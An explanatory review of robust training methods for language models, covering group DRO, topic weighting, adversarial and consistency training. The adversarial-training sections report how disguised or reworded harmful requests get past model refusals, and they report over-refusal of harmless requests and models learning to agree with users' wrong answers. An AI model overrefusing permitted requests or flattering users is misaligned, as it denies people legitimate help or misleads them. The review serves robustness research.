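| Group 1 | label 0 half the time | always label 1 |
| Group 2 | always label 0 | label 1 half the time |

The feature matches the label 75% of the time in each group, so it matches 75% of the time in any mixture of them, and no choice of group weights can remove the correlation. Giving Group 2 more weight adds examples that break the link between feature 1 and label 1, but it also strengthens the link between feature 0 and label 0.

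They built a similar conflict into MultiNLI by splitting the negation words into two sets, "nobody" and "nothing" in one and "no" and "never" in the other. In one training group, words from the first set always signalled contradiction and words from the second never did. In another group, this was reversed. They also tested group DRO on detecting toxic tweets, defining groups by the writer's apparent dialect alone instead of by both dialect and label.

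| Training method | MultiNLI, worst group | Toxic tweets, worst group |
|---|---|---|
| ERM | 70.8% | 34.3% |
| Group DRO, suitable groups | 77.9% | 56.0% |
| Group DRO, unsuitable groups | 69.7% | 35.2% |
| Group and example weights, unsuitable groups | 75.3% | 48.4% |

Group DRO did no better than ERM when the groups were unsuitable. The MultiNLI groups are a deliberately difficult case, but a developer might divide tweets by dialect in practice. Grouping the tweets by automatic clustering didn't help either, and worst-group accuracy was 32.8%.

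The last row shows Zhou and colleagues' own method, which also gives more weight to high-loss examples within each group. It recovered much of the lost gain, reaching 45.1% accuracy in the worst group on the automatic clusters, although average accuracy fell from 79.7% to 70.7%. But the researchers selected every model by its worst-group accuracy on correctly grouped validation data, so even this method required knowing the right groups.

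### Rare topics in language modelling

Pretraining text has no ready-made minority groups like those in MultiNLI, but it covers some topics much more than others. Oren, Sagawa and colleagues (2019), in *Distributionally Robust Language Modeling*, trained small transformers on 500,000 sentences from Yelp restaurant reviews and tested them on other Yelp sentences. They measured perplexity, the exponential of the average log loss per word. A perplexity of 32 corresponds to the uncertainty of choosing among 32 equally likely words.

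A model trained on the reviews alone had a perplexity of 32. Adding enough news text to make the reviews only 10% of the training data raised this to 43, even though the number of reviews stayed the same. Oren and colleagues attribute the increase to training on the average loss, which gives more weight to common topics. Part of the increase may simply be because every model trained for the same number of steps, so the model trained on the mixture processed review sentences only about a tenth as often.

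To give rare text more weight, they started from conditional value at risk (CVaR), a measure from finance. For a fraction $\alpha$, the CVaR objective is

$$\sup_{Q:\ \alpha Q(x)\,\le\, P(x)\ \text{for all } x}\ \mathbb{E}_{x\sim Q}[\ell(\theta;x)].$$

Under this condition, a sentence can be at most $1/\alpha$ times as common in $Q$ as in the training distribution $P$. With $\alpha=0.2$, the objective is the average loss on the worst fifth of the data.

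This worked badly when applied to individual sentences, with perplexity above 80. The sentences with the highest loss include ungrammatical and garbled ones, and a model trained to do well on them uses its capacity on text that hardly anyone writes. A sentence can have a high loss because the model has not learned to predict it, or because it is nearly impossible to predict.

Topic CVaR considers only worst cases made up of whole topics. Oren and colleagues used a standard clustering method to sort the sentences into ten topics, then limited each topic's weight to at most $1/\alpha$ times its share of the data. If two topics each make up 10% of the data and have the highest losses, then with $\alpha=0.2$ each gets half of the weight and the others get none. In practice, they kept a small weight on every topic for stability.

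They also corrected for the fact that some topics are harder to predict than others. In place of the log loss, they used the difference between the model's loss and the lowest loss possible on that topic:

$$\mathbb{E}_{x\sim P_z}\big[\log P_z(x) - \log p_\theta(x)\big],$$

where $P_z$ is the true distribution of sentences on topic $z$ and $p_\theta$ is the model. Take invented figures in which the model's loss is 4.6 on news and 4.0 on reviews, while the lowest possible losses are 4.5 and 3.5. Plain loss would put the weight on news, where the model can improve by only 0.1. The corrected loss puts it on reviews, where it can improve by 0.5. Nobody knows the true distribution, so the researchers estimated each topic's difficulty with a bigram model.

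When reviews made up 10% of the training data, topic CVaR cut perplexity on Yelp by 5.5 points, about half of the increase caused by adding news. Without the correction for difficulty, training concentrated almost entirely on news and the model did poorly on reviews.

The experiments also tested the models on TripAdvisor hotel reviews, which were not in the training data. Topic CVaR lowered perplexity there by 4 points compared with ordinary training. This is the closest the experiments come to showing robustness to an unseen source. But hotel reviews resemble restaurant reviews, so giving restaurant reviews more weight should help on both. The result doesn't show that the model would do better on legal documents or computer code.

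### Domain weights and invariant training

DoReMi (Xie et al., 2023) uses group DRO to choose the mixture of text for pretraining. It first trains a small model while adjusting the weight on each domain of the corpus, such as web pages or books. As in topic CVaR, the weights depend on how far each domain's loss is above a reference level. DoReMi then trains a larger model with the ordinary average loss on text resampled according to those weights, so the worst-case objective affects the larger model only through the data mixture.

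Peyrard and colleagues tried another alternative, a version of invariant risk minimisation, which favours features that are equally useful in every training environment. Their version gives each environment its own output layer and averages the layers' predictions, rather than adding a penalty term. Training alternates between environments, and each step updates only the current environment's output layer and the shared main body of the model.

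In one test, they continued training two small language models on clean Wikipedia articles and the full HTML code of other Wikipedia pages, then measured perplexity on clean articles. For RoBERTa, perplexity was 3.93 after ordinary training and 3.66 after invariant training. A simpler method, which gave each environment its own output layer but did not average the predictions, reached 3.74, so most of the gain came without the full invariance procedure. For DistilBERT, invariant training lowered perplexity from 4.71 to 4.43, while the simpler method lowered it only to 4.65. The test is narrow because a separate filter could remove the HTML, and clean articles were already one of the training environments.

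### The worst source in post-training

Developers combine post-training data from separate sources, which form natural groups. *Dynamic Minimax Regret Optimization for Robust LLM Post-Training* (Zang, Dong and colleagues, October 2026) applies worst-source training to supervised fine-tuning, preference optimisation and reinforcement learning. The method changes only which source supplies the next batch.

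At each step, it estimates the current loss of every source from recent batches, giving older batches less weight. It then picks the source with the highest value of

$$\hat\mu_k + c\,\sqrt{\frac{1}{N_k}},$$

where $\hat\mu_k$ is the estimated loss of source $k$, $N_k$ is the discounted number of recent batches from it, and $c$ combines several constants. The second term grows when the method has not used a source for a while, because its estimate may be out of date. The worst source changed 20 to 41 times per 1,000 training steps on average, depending on the type of training, so a fixed choice of source would not have worked well.

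The "regret" in the title compares the largest source loss at each step with the lowest value any model could achieve for that largest loss. For convex losses, Zang and colleagues prove that the average regret over $T$ steps shrinks roughly as $T^{-1/4}$, so halving it takes about 16 times as many steps. The proof doesn't cover neural networks, whose losses are not convex.

The table compares uniform sampling with worst-source sampling. It lists accuracy on the worst source, then average accuracy, with uniform sampling first in each pair.

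| Training and model | Worst source | Average |
|---|---|---|
| Fine-tuning, Qwen2.5-7B | 27.15% → 28.52% | 39.36% → 37.89% |
| Fine-tuning, Llama3.1-8B | 22.07% → 24.22% | 25.98% → 25.29% |
| Preference optimisation, Qwen2.5-3B | 76.76% → 79.33% | 80.53% → 81.59% |
| Preference optimisation, Llama3.2-3B | 73.79% → 77.42% | 81.06% → 81.88% |
| Reinforcement learning on puzzles, Qwen2.5-1.5B | 18.89% → 21.81% | 28.98% → 28.74% |
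| Reinforcement learning on common sense, GLM4-9B | 77.91% → 84.88% | 84.08% → 87.74% |

Accuracy on the worst source rose in all six settings, while average accuracy rose in three and fell in three. This suggests that worst-source training sometimes sacrifices average accuracy and sometimes makes better use of the training steps.

Several of the gains are uncertain. All the worst-source scores for fine-tuning are multiples of 1/512, which suggests that each test had 512 questions. The gains would then be 7 and 11 more correct answers, small enough to be chance. The scores on common sense are multiples of 1/86, so the gain of seven points may be only six more correct answers. The result for Qwen2.5-3B under preference optimisation is more reliable, since three runs gave an average gain of 2.57 points with a spread of 1.04.

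The preference optimisation and reinforcement learning experiments took their test questions from the same sources as the training data, so their gains show better performance on the worst known source but give little evidence about performance on a new one. The fine-tuning experiments used tests of school mathematics and instruction-following, which differed somewhat from the training data. Their gains were the smallest, and both averages fell.

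A rule based on plain loss can also favour a source just because it is hard to predict, as Oren and colleagues found with news. A rival method in the preference experiments corrects for this by first training a specialist model on each source, then measuring how much worse the main model does than the specialist. It scored 80.25% on the worst source with Qwen2.5-3B and 77.37% with Llama3.2-3B, about the same as the plain-loss method, which takes less compute. Plain loss therefore seems to have been adequate for these sources.

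### Hard problems as groups

In reinforcement learning for reasoning, developers can also group prompts by how often the model solves them. Panaganti, Liang and colleagues did this with about 14,000 mathematics problems in *Group Distributionally Robust Optimization-Driven Reinforcement Learning for LLM Reasoning* (January 2026). They sorted the problems into bins by the model's recent success rate on each one, and moved problems between bins as those rates changed.

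The word "group" has two meanings here. In GRPO, a group is several answers to one prompt. In group DRO, it is a set of different prompts, in this case a difficulty bin. GRPO compares each answer's reward $r_j$ with the mean $\mu$ and standard deviation $\sigma$ of the rewards for the same prompt:

$$A_j = \frac{r_j-\mu}{\sigma+\varepsilon},$$

where $\varepsilon$ is a small constant. If one of four answers is correct, its score $A_j$ is about 1.73 and each wrong answer's is about −0.58. Training makes answers with positive scores more likely and those with negative scores less likely.

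Panaganti and colleagues tested two methods separately. One multiplies these scores by a weight that grows exponentially with the recent average loss of the prompt's bin. With full information about the $B$ bin losses $L_b$, such weights would minimise a smooth version of the worst-group loss:

$$\frac{1}{\eta}\log\sum_{b=1}^{B}e^{\eta L_b(\theta)}.$$

This value is at least the largest bin loss and exceeds it by at most $(\log B)/\eta$. The other method changes how many answers the model samples for each prompt, keeping the average at four, and leaves the weights unchanged. In theory, the number of answers should be proportional to the square root of the variance in the training signal, so a bin with four times the variance should get twice as many answers per prompt.

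The measure they emphasise is pass@8, the share of questions for which at least one of eight answers is correct.

| Model | GRPO | Changing weights | Changing number of answers |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-1.7B | 50.74% | 55.68% | 56.14% |
| Qwen3-4B | 56.31% | 63.70% | 62.27% |
| Qwen3-8B | 62.04% | 67.60% | 67.75% |

The improvements are about 9% to 13% in relative terms, or 5 to 7 percentage points. All the scores come from each run's best checkpoint, which can make them somewhat optimistic.

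These results are only weak evidence for the worst-case objective. The benchmarks in the table measure overall performance, and changing the number of answers helped about as much as changing the weights. Both methods direct more training effort to problems the model can learn from, which may be enough to explain the gains. More answers to a prompt also make the training signal less noisy, even if the prompt's weight in the objective stays the same.

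The changes in the weights support this explanation. Early in training, the weights shifted towards problems that the model solved more often than the typical problem in the data, not towards those it never solved. The formula for $A_j$ suggests why weighting the hardest problems would have little effect. If all four answers are wrong, every score is zero, and a larger weight cannot change that. This is similar to the earlier difficulty with networks that have zero training loss, except that here the model has failed on the prompt.

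As the models improved, training shifted toward harder problems. Panaganti and colleagues call this an emergent curriculum, meaning that the order of training follows what the model is ready to learn. A curriculum can raise scores on hard problems without reducing a model's reliance on spurious features.

In a smaller study on the MATH benchmark, the researchers measured the worst group directly. Accuracy with one answer per question rose from 33.9% under GRPO to 39.6% under the reweighting method. The main experiment also gave some evidence of transfer, since scores on GPQA, a set of science questions, rose by 1.1 to 5.3 points after training on mathematics. But GPQA tests reasoning more generally, and the researchers say they did not systematically test distribution shift.

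### The worst plausible reward

Training for the worst case can also account for uncertainty about the reward. In reinforcement learning from human feedback, the reward model only approximates people's preferences, and with enough training the language model's reward score can keep rising while the quality of its answers falls.

Wang, Liu and Blanchet (2026), in *Wasserstein Distributionally Robust Regret Optimization for Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback*, published in May 2026, consider a set $\mathcal{U}$ of rewards close to the learned one. Standard DRO would maximise the expected reward under the least favourable of them. They instead minimise the largest regret:

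$$\min_{\pi}\ \max_{r\in\mathcal{U}}\ \Big[\max_{\beta} J_r(\beta)-J_r(\pi)\Big].$$

$J_r(\pi)$ is the average reward of model $\pi$ under reward $r$, and $\beta$ is the best model for that reward. Regret is how much $\pi$ loses because developers had to choose it before knowing which reward was right. The correction in topic CVaR is similar, since it also compares a model with what is achievable in each case.

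To see how the two objectives differ, suppose a prompt has three possible answers and the true rewards may differ from the learned ones by a total of 0.5. The best probabilities for each objective are then as follows.

| Answer | Learned reward | Standard DRO | Regret |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | 1.0 | 50% | 70% |
| B | 0.8 | 50% | 30% |
| C | 0 | 0% | 0% |

For standard DRO, the worst case lowers the reward of the answer that the model gives most often, so the model does best by giving answers A and B equally often. The regret objective also accounts for the possibility that an answer the model rarely gives is better than it looks, so its solution gives B some probability but still favours A. Wang and colleagues prove that if the learned reward ranks the answers correctly, the true reward of the regret solution is at least as high as that of the DRO solution.

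A model with 0.5 billion parameters was trained against one reward model and evaluated with a stronger one. Averaged over five runs, the regret method's highest improvement over the starting model was 1.43, compared with 1.27 for GRPO and 0.79 for standard DRO. A simpler variant of the regret method reached 1.17, less than GRPO, so the gain over GRPO depended on the details of the algorithm, including a set of plausible rewards that grew as the model moved away from its starting point.

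The low score for standard DRO supports the warning by Sagawa and colleagues that guarding against implausible cases can make a model too cautious. However, the experiment doesn't test robustness to unfamiliar prompts. $J_r$ is an average over prompts, so a rare type of prompt keeps its small weight even under the worst plausible reward. Another reward model, rather than people, did the evaluation, and it may share some of the first one's errors.

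## Experiments that train for stability under perturbation

Group DRO takes a maximum over groups of examples. Adversarial training instead minimises the perturbation risk defined at the start, estimated on the training examples:

$$\hat\theta_{\text{adv}} = \arg\min_{\theta}\ \frac{1}{n}\sum_{i=1}^{n}\ \max_{\delta\in\Delta}\ \ell(\theta; x_i+\delta, y_i),$$

where $\Delta$ is again the set of allowed changes. Training alternates between two steps. An inner search finds the change to each example that raises the loss most, and an outer step adjusts the parameters to lower the loss on the changed example.

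Suppose a question has three wordings, with losses of 0.1, 0.2 and 2.1. If the training data contain only the first wording, ERM uses a loss of 0.1. Data augmentation adds the other two wordings to the data, which makes the average loss 0.8. Adversarial training uses the highest loss, 2.1. It takes the worst case within each example but still averages across examples, so rare types of question keep their small weight.

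### Searching over text

Researchers first developed adversarial training for images, where every pixel can change slightly. Wang and colleagues point out that gradient-based methods don't carry over directly to text because words are discrete. A small step away from one word usually doesn't lead to another, so the inner search has to try actual texts. With a vocabulary of 50,000 tokens, a 20-token question has about a million variants that differ in one token and about 475 billion that differ in two.

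Most of those variants change the meaning or make no sense, and no automatic check reliably separates them from harmless rewordings. If a variant changes the correct answer but keeps the original label, training on it teaches the model the wrong answer.

The search also takes a lot of computation, because it has to start again as the model changes. *Information Theoretic Adversarial Training of Large Language Models* (2026) describes it as often impractical for large language models. For models with 7 billion parameters, *MixAT* (2025) reports that one earlier method, which searched over text throughout training, used eight processors for 16 hours, at an estimated cost of $192. In another comparison at that size, it reports that using text search for only a tenth of the training prompts raised the training time from about 2 hours to 16.

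### Small changes to internal vectors

The common alternative to changing words is to change numbers inside the model. A language model turns each token into a vector (a list of numbers) before processing it. These vectors can vary continuously, so the gradient shows which small change would raise the loss fastest, and the inner search needs only a few steps. Instead of requiring that the meaning stay the same, these methods usually limit how far the vectors may move. A variant called latent adversarial training changes the vectors in the model's later layers. The survey by Wang and colleagues lists methods of this general kind from as early as 2017.

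*MixAT* notes that most of the changed vectors do not correspond to real text. The model therefore trains on many inputs that no user could type, and the set of allowed changes may still leave out realistic rewordings. Only tests on real text can show whether the resulting robustness is useful.

### Refusing reworded requests

Most recent work of this kind on language models concerns safety, and trains a model to keep refusing a harmful request when a user disguises it. Training lowers the probability of a harmful answer and raises the probability of a refusal, while a further term in the loss preserves the model's ordinary behaviour. The earlier definition of a perturbation required the altered prompt to keep its meaning. That requirement doesn't apply here, because the model should not give the harmful answer to any prompt.

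*MixAT* first paraphrases a request and then changes the paraphrase's vectors. The table shows results for Llama3-8B, an open model with 8 billion parameters. The first column of figures gives the share of harmful requests that the model answered in at least one of seven tests. The next gives how often it complied with harmless requests that resemble harmful ones, and the last gives its accuracy on MMLU, a multiple-choice test of general knowledge.

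| Added training | Harmful requests answered | Harmless requests answered | MMLU |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 90.0% | 98.0% | 60.8% |
| Vector changes | 82.5% | 48.4% | 58.0% |
| Paraphrases | 70.0% | 84.4% | 60.2% |
| Vector changes to paraphrases | 25.0% | 40.0% | 59.1% |

The combined method made the model much harder to misuse and barely affected its general knowledge, but the model then refused most of the harmless requests. Its score on a conversation test also fell from 73.3 to 55.6. Results were similar for a model with 32 billion parameters, where the share of requests answered fell from 100% to 7.5% for harmful requests and from 98.8% to 47.2% for harmless ones. There were only 40 harmful requests, so each counts for 2.5 percentage points.

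Kumar and Mishra say that adversarial training often lowers performance on unaltered data. The theory of weak features predicts this drop, but the excessive refusals may have a simpler cause. Training rewards the model for refusing anything similar to a harmful request, and the harmless requests in this test are deliberately similar to harmful ones. *Understanding and Improving Continuous Adversarial Training for LLMs via In-context Learning Theory* (2026) reports a better balance between robustness and usefulness after adding a penalty on the model's token vectors. However, changing the penalty's strength made little difference, so it is unclear how much the penalty contributed.

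### A kind of rewording left out of training

The model in *MixAT* also resisted several kinds of altered request that it had not trained on, including ones written by people. *Closing the Distribution Gap in Adversarial Training for LLMs* tested a version of the *MixAT* method on Llama3-8B, using natural-sounding rewordings of harmful requests. A diffusion language model, which can fill in a prompt to suit a given answer, produced the rewordings. With them, 77% of harmful requests succeeded, compared with at most 4% under four other kinds of test.

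They also trained models on vector changes, on the generated rewordings, or on both. The table shows how often harmful requests succeeded after two kinds of change.

| Added training | Random changes to the text | Natural rewordings |
|---|---|---|
| None | 99% | 98% |
| Vector changes | 0% | 88% |
| Generated rewordings | 88% | 23% |
| Both | 0% | 32% |

Each kind of training protected mainly against one kind of change. The low figures for natural rewordings don't show robustness to a new kind of change, because the training and test prompts came from the same kind of generator, although the underlying requests came from different collections. The model trained on both also became less likely to answer harmless requests. Its compliance score fell from 0.66 to 0.46, while its MMLU score stayed at about 64%.

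The researchers attribute the failure to the gap between the true risk and its estimate from a fixed list of prompts. The inner maximum is taken only over the neighbourhood of each listed prompt. A request in the past tense or in another language is natural but can lie outside all of these neighbourhoods.

Generating more prompts reduced this gap. When the number of generated prompts per harmful request rose from 1 to 16, the success rate of natural rewordings fell from 54% to 22%. The choice of prompts also mattered. Training on 16 rewordings that had worked well against the original model gave 78% robustness, compared with 39% for 16 that had worked badly.

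A theorem in the paper bounds the remaining gap. If the loss never exceeds $M$ and the generator's prompts differ from real ones by at most $\varepsilon$ on average, in a standard measure of distance between distributions, then

$$|R_{\text{real}}(\theta)-R_{\text{generated}}(\theta)| \le 2M\varepsilon.$$

With $\varepsilon=0.1$, the two risks could still differ by a fifth of the maximum loss. Nobody knows $\varepsilon$ for natural language, so the theorem supports improving the generator but gives no guarantee for a particular model.

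### Paraphrases of ordinary requests

Fu and Barez (2025), in *Same Question, Different Words*, applied the idea to everyday requests. They had found that the paraphrases a model handles worst tend to lie further from the original request in its internal vectors, though the correlation was modest, at 0.36. Their inner search therefore moves the vectors as far as possible while keeping the loss close to its original value:

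$$\max_{\delta}\ \|\delta\| \quad\text{subject to}\quad |\ell_\delta-\ell_0|\le\varepsilon.$$

Here $\ell_0$ is the loss on the original request and $\ell_\delta$ is the loss after the change. The limit on the loss is a proxy for unchanged meaning, but it excludes the changes that raise the loss most, which are the ones a worst-case objective would train on.

The test used 100 requests, each with ten human-checked paraphrases. The score is the chance that another model picks the tested model's response over GPT-4's. The table compares ordinary fine-tuning with the paper's method.

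| Model | Worst paraphrase | Average paraphrase | Original wording |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-3-8B | 1.44% → 1.99% | 15.39% → 15.48% | 15.06% → 12.56% |
| Mistral-7B | 0.01% → 1.59% | 12.62% → 14.05% | 7.85% → 11.05% |
| Llama-2-13B (40 requests) | 0.04% → 4.01% | 13.24% → 14.08% | 12.47% → 13.31% |

Accuracy on standard benchmarks changed by less than a point on average for the two smaller models. But the gains on the worst paraphrase are too small to be convincing. With Llama-3-8B, the method scored 1.99% on the worst paraphrase in one experiment and 4.98% in a separate experiment in the same paper, a difference larger than the gain attributed to the method on this model.

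One of the rival methods trained the model to respond similarly to different paraphrases. On Llama-3-8B, this made the quality of responses more uniform but lower on average. The worst score rose from 1.44% to 3.09%, a larger gain than the vector method produced, while the average score fell from 15.39% to 11.64% and the best score from 47.24% to 37.76%.

### Consistency training

That rival method is a form of consistency training, which rewards a model for giving the same answer to varied versions of a prompt. Africa and Mani (2026), in *Consistency Training Can Entrench Misalignment*, write its objective as

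$$\mathbb{E}_{x,\tau_1,\tau_2}\big[d\big(f_\theta(x,\tau_1),\,f_\theta(x,\tau_2)\big)\big],$$

where $\tau_1$ and $\tau_2$ are two ways of presenting the prompt or sampling an answer, $f_\theta$ is the model's output or internal state, and $d$ measures the difference between the two results. Like adversarial training, this is an average over prompts.

The consistency loss does not use the correct label $y$, so nobody has to label the data, but it also does not penalise a model for making the same mistake on every version of an input. Suppose a model assigns a 95% probability of being positive to two versions of a negative review. If $d$ is the squared difference between the probabilities, the loss is zero. A model that assigns 5% to one version and 30% to the other has a higher loss, although it classifies both correctly.

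The model's initial answers therefore matter. Some methods generate several answers to a prompt and train the model on one of them. If a method always chose the most common answer, a model that was right 60% of the time on a yes-or-no question would become right every time, and one that was right 40% of the time would become wrong every time.

### The false link between ambiance and good reviews

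In a study published in June 2026, Africa and Mani tested how consistency training affects a known shortcut. From a set of restaurant reviews, they kept only positive reviews that mentioned the ambiance and negative reviews that did not. They trained open models with 7 to 70 billion parameters to rate the sentiment of about 2,000 of these reviews from 0 to 4. In this training set, both the opinion in a review and the mention of ambiance showed whether the review was positive, so the data did not favour relying on the opinion.

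The researchers then tested the models on 4,279 reviews that broke the pattern. Before consistency training, the models followed the false link on about 40% of them. The researchers next applied one of seven consistency methods. Five of these fine-tuned the model on its own answers, and two directly penalised differences between its responses or internal states on paired prompts.

Consistency training had no systematic effect on models' use of the false link as a shortcut. Use of the shortcut fell in 86 of 173 runs, and individual runs often changed by ten points or more in either direction. Of the two direct penalties, matching internal states raised shortcut use by an average of 9.5 points and matching responses lowered it by an average of 13.2, but neither result was statistically significant. Models trained with these penalties also averaged only 28% and 26% on MMLU, where guessing gives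 25%, so some of the apparent change in shortcut use may reflect general damage to the models.

The results were more encouraging for the two largest models, whose use of the shortcut fell in nine of ten runs, by an average of 25.5 points over all ten. These runs applied five methods to two related models with a single random seed, so they are weak evidence that size makes the difference. The researchers controlled for the effect of additional fine-tuning only on smaller models, where training on a model's own answers without any consistency step changed use of the shortcut by 1.2 points on average.

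The five answer-generating methods would not remove this shortcut, probably because they vary the sampling, the answer format or the number of drafts but leave the review unchanged. If the review mentions the ambiance, a model that relies on that mention sees it every time and can be perfectly consistent. Comparing each review with a copy that omits the ambiance would penalise that model, but someone would first have to suspect that the word was a problem.

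A stable mistake can even become more common. In another part of the study, models had learned to agree with users who gave wrong answers to arithmetic problems, and consistency training reduced this in only 43 of 174 runs. Africa and Mani note that earlier experiments found the opposite. They suggest that the earlier models mostly gave honest answers to begin with, and that training reinforced those answers.

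### Whether the gain comes from the objective

Adding a stability term is a fairly direct test of the claim that the average loss lacks one. The results mostly support the claim for the kinds of change included in training. The safety-trained models became far more stable under those changes with almost no loss of general knowledge, so ordinary training had left room for a large improvement in stability. However, these models also received new prompts and new target answers, so the comparison doesn't isolate the effect of the stability term.

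The results for paraphrases suggest that much of the improvement came from the data. In *MixAT*, training on paraphrases alone cut the success rate of that kind of paraphrase on Llama3-8B from 45% to 2.5%, even though it chose persuasion strategies at random and did no vector search for the worst case. In the experiments with generated rewordings, training without the inner maximum did slightly better on natural rewordings than training with it (23% against 32%, where lower is better). Minimising the ordinary average loss can therefore produce stability when the examples include the right variations. The inner maximum helped most against random changes to the text, which the generated examples did not cover.

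Protection can extend somewhat beyond the changes used in training. *Johnny Still Receives Spam SMS* (2026) describes a spam filter based on BERT that was trained on some kinds of altered message and tested on others. This training raised its accuracy on messages with look-alike letters, which it had not trained on, from 41.3% to 79.7%. That was still 19.8 points below the accuracy of a filter with full adversarial training. The researchers conclude that robustness carries over well between similar changes but only partly to changes that work differently. As with the groups in group DRO, developers have to decide in advance which changes matter.
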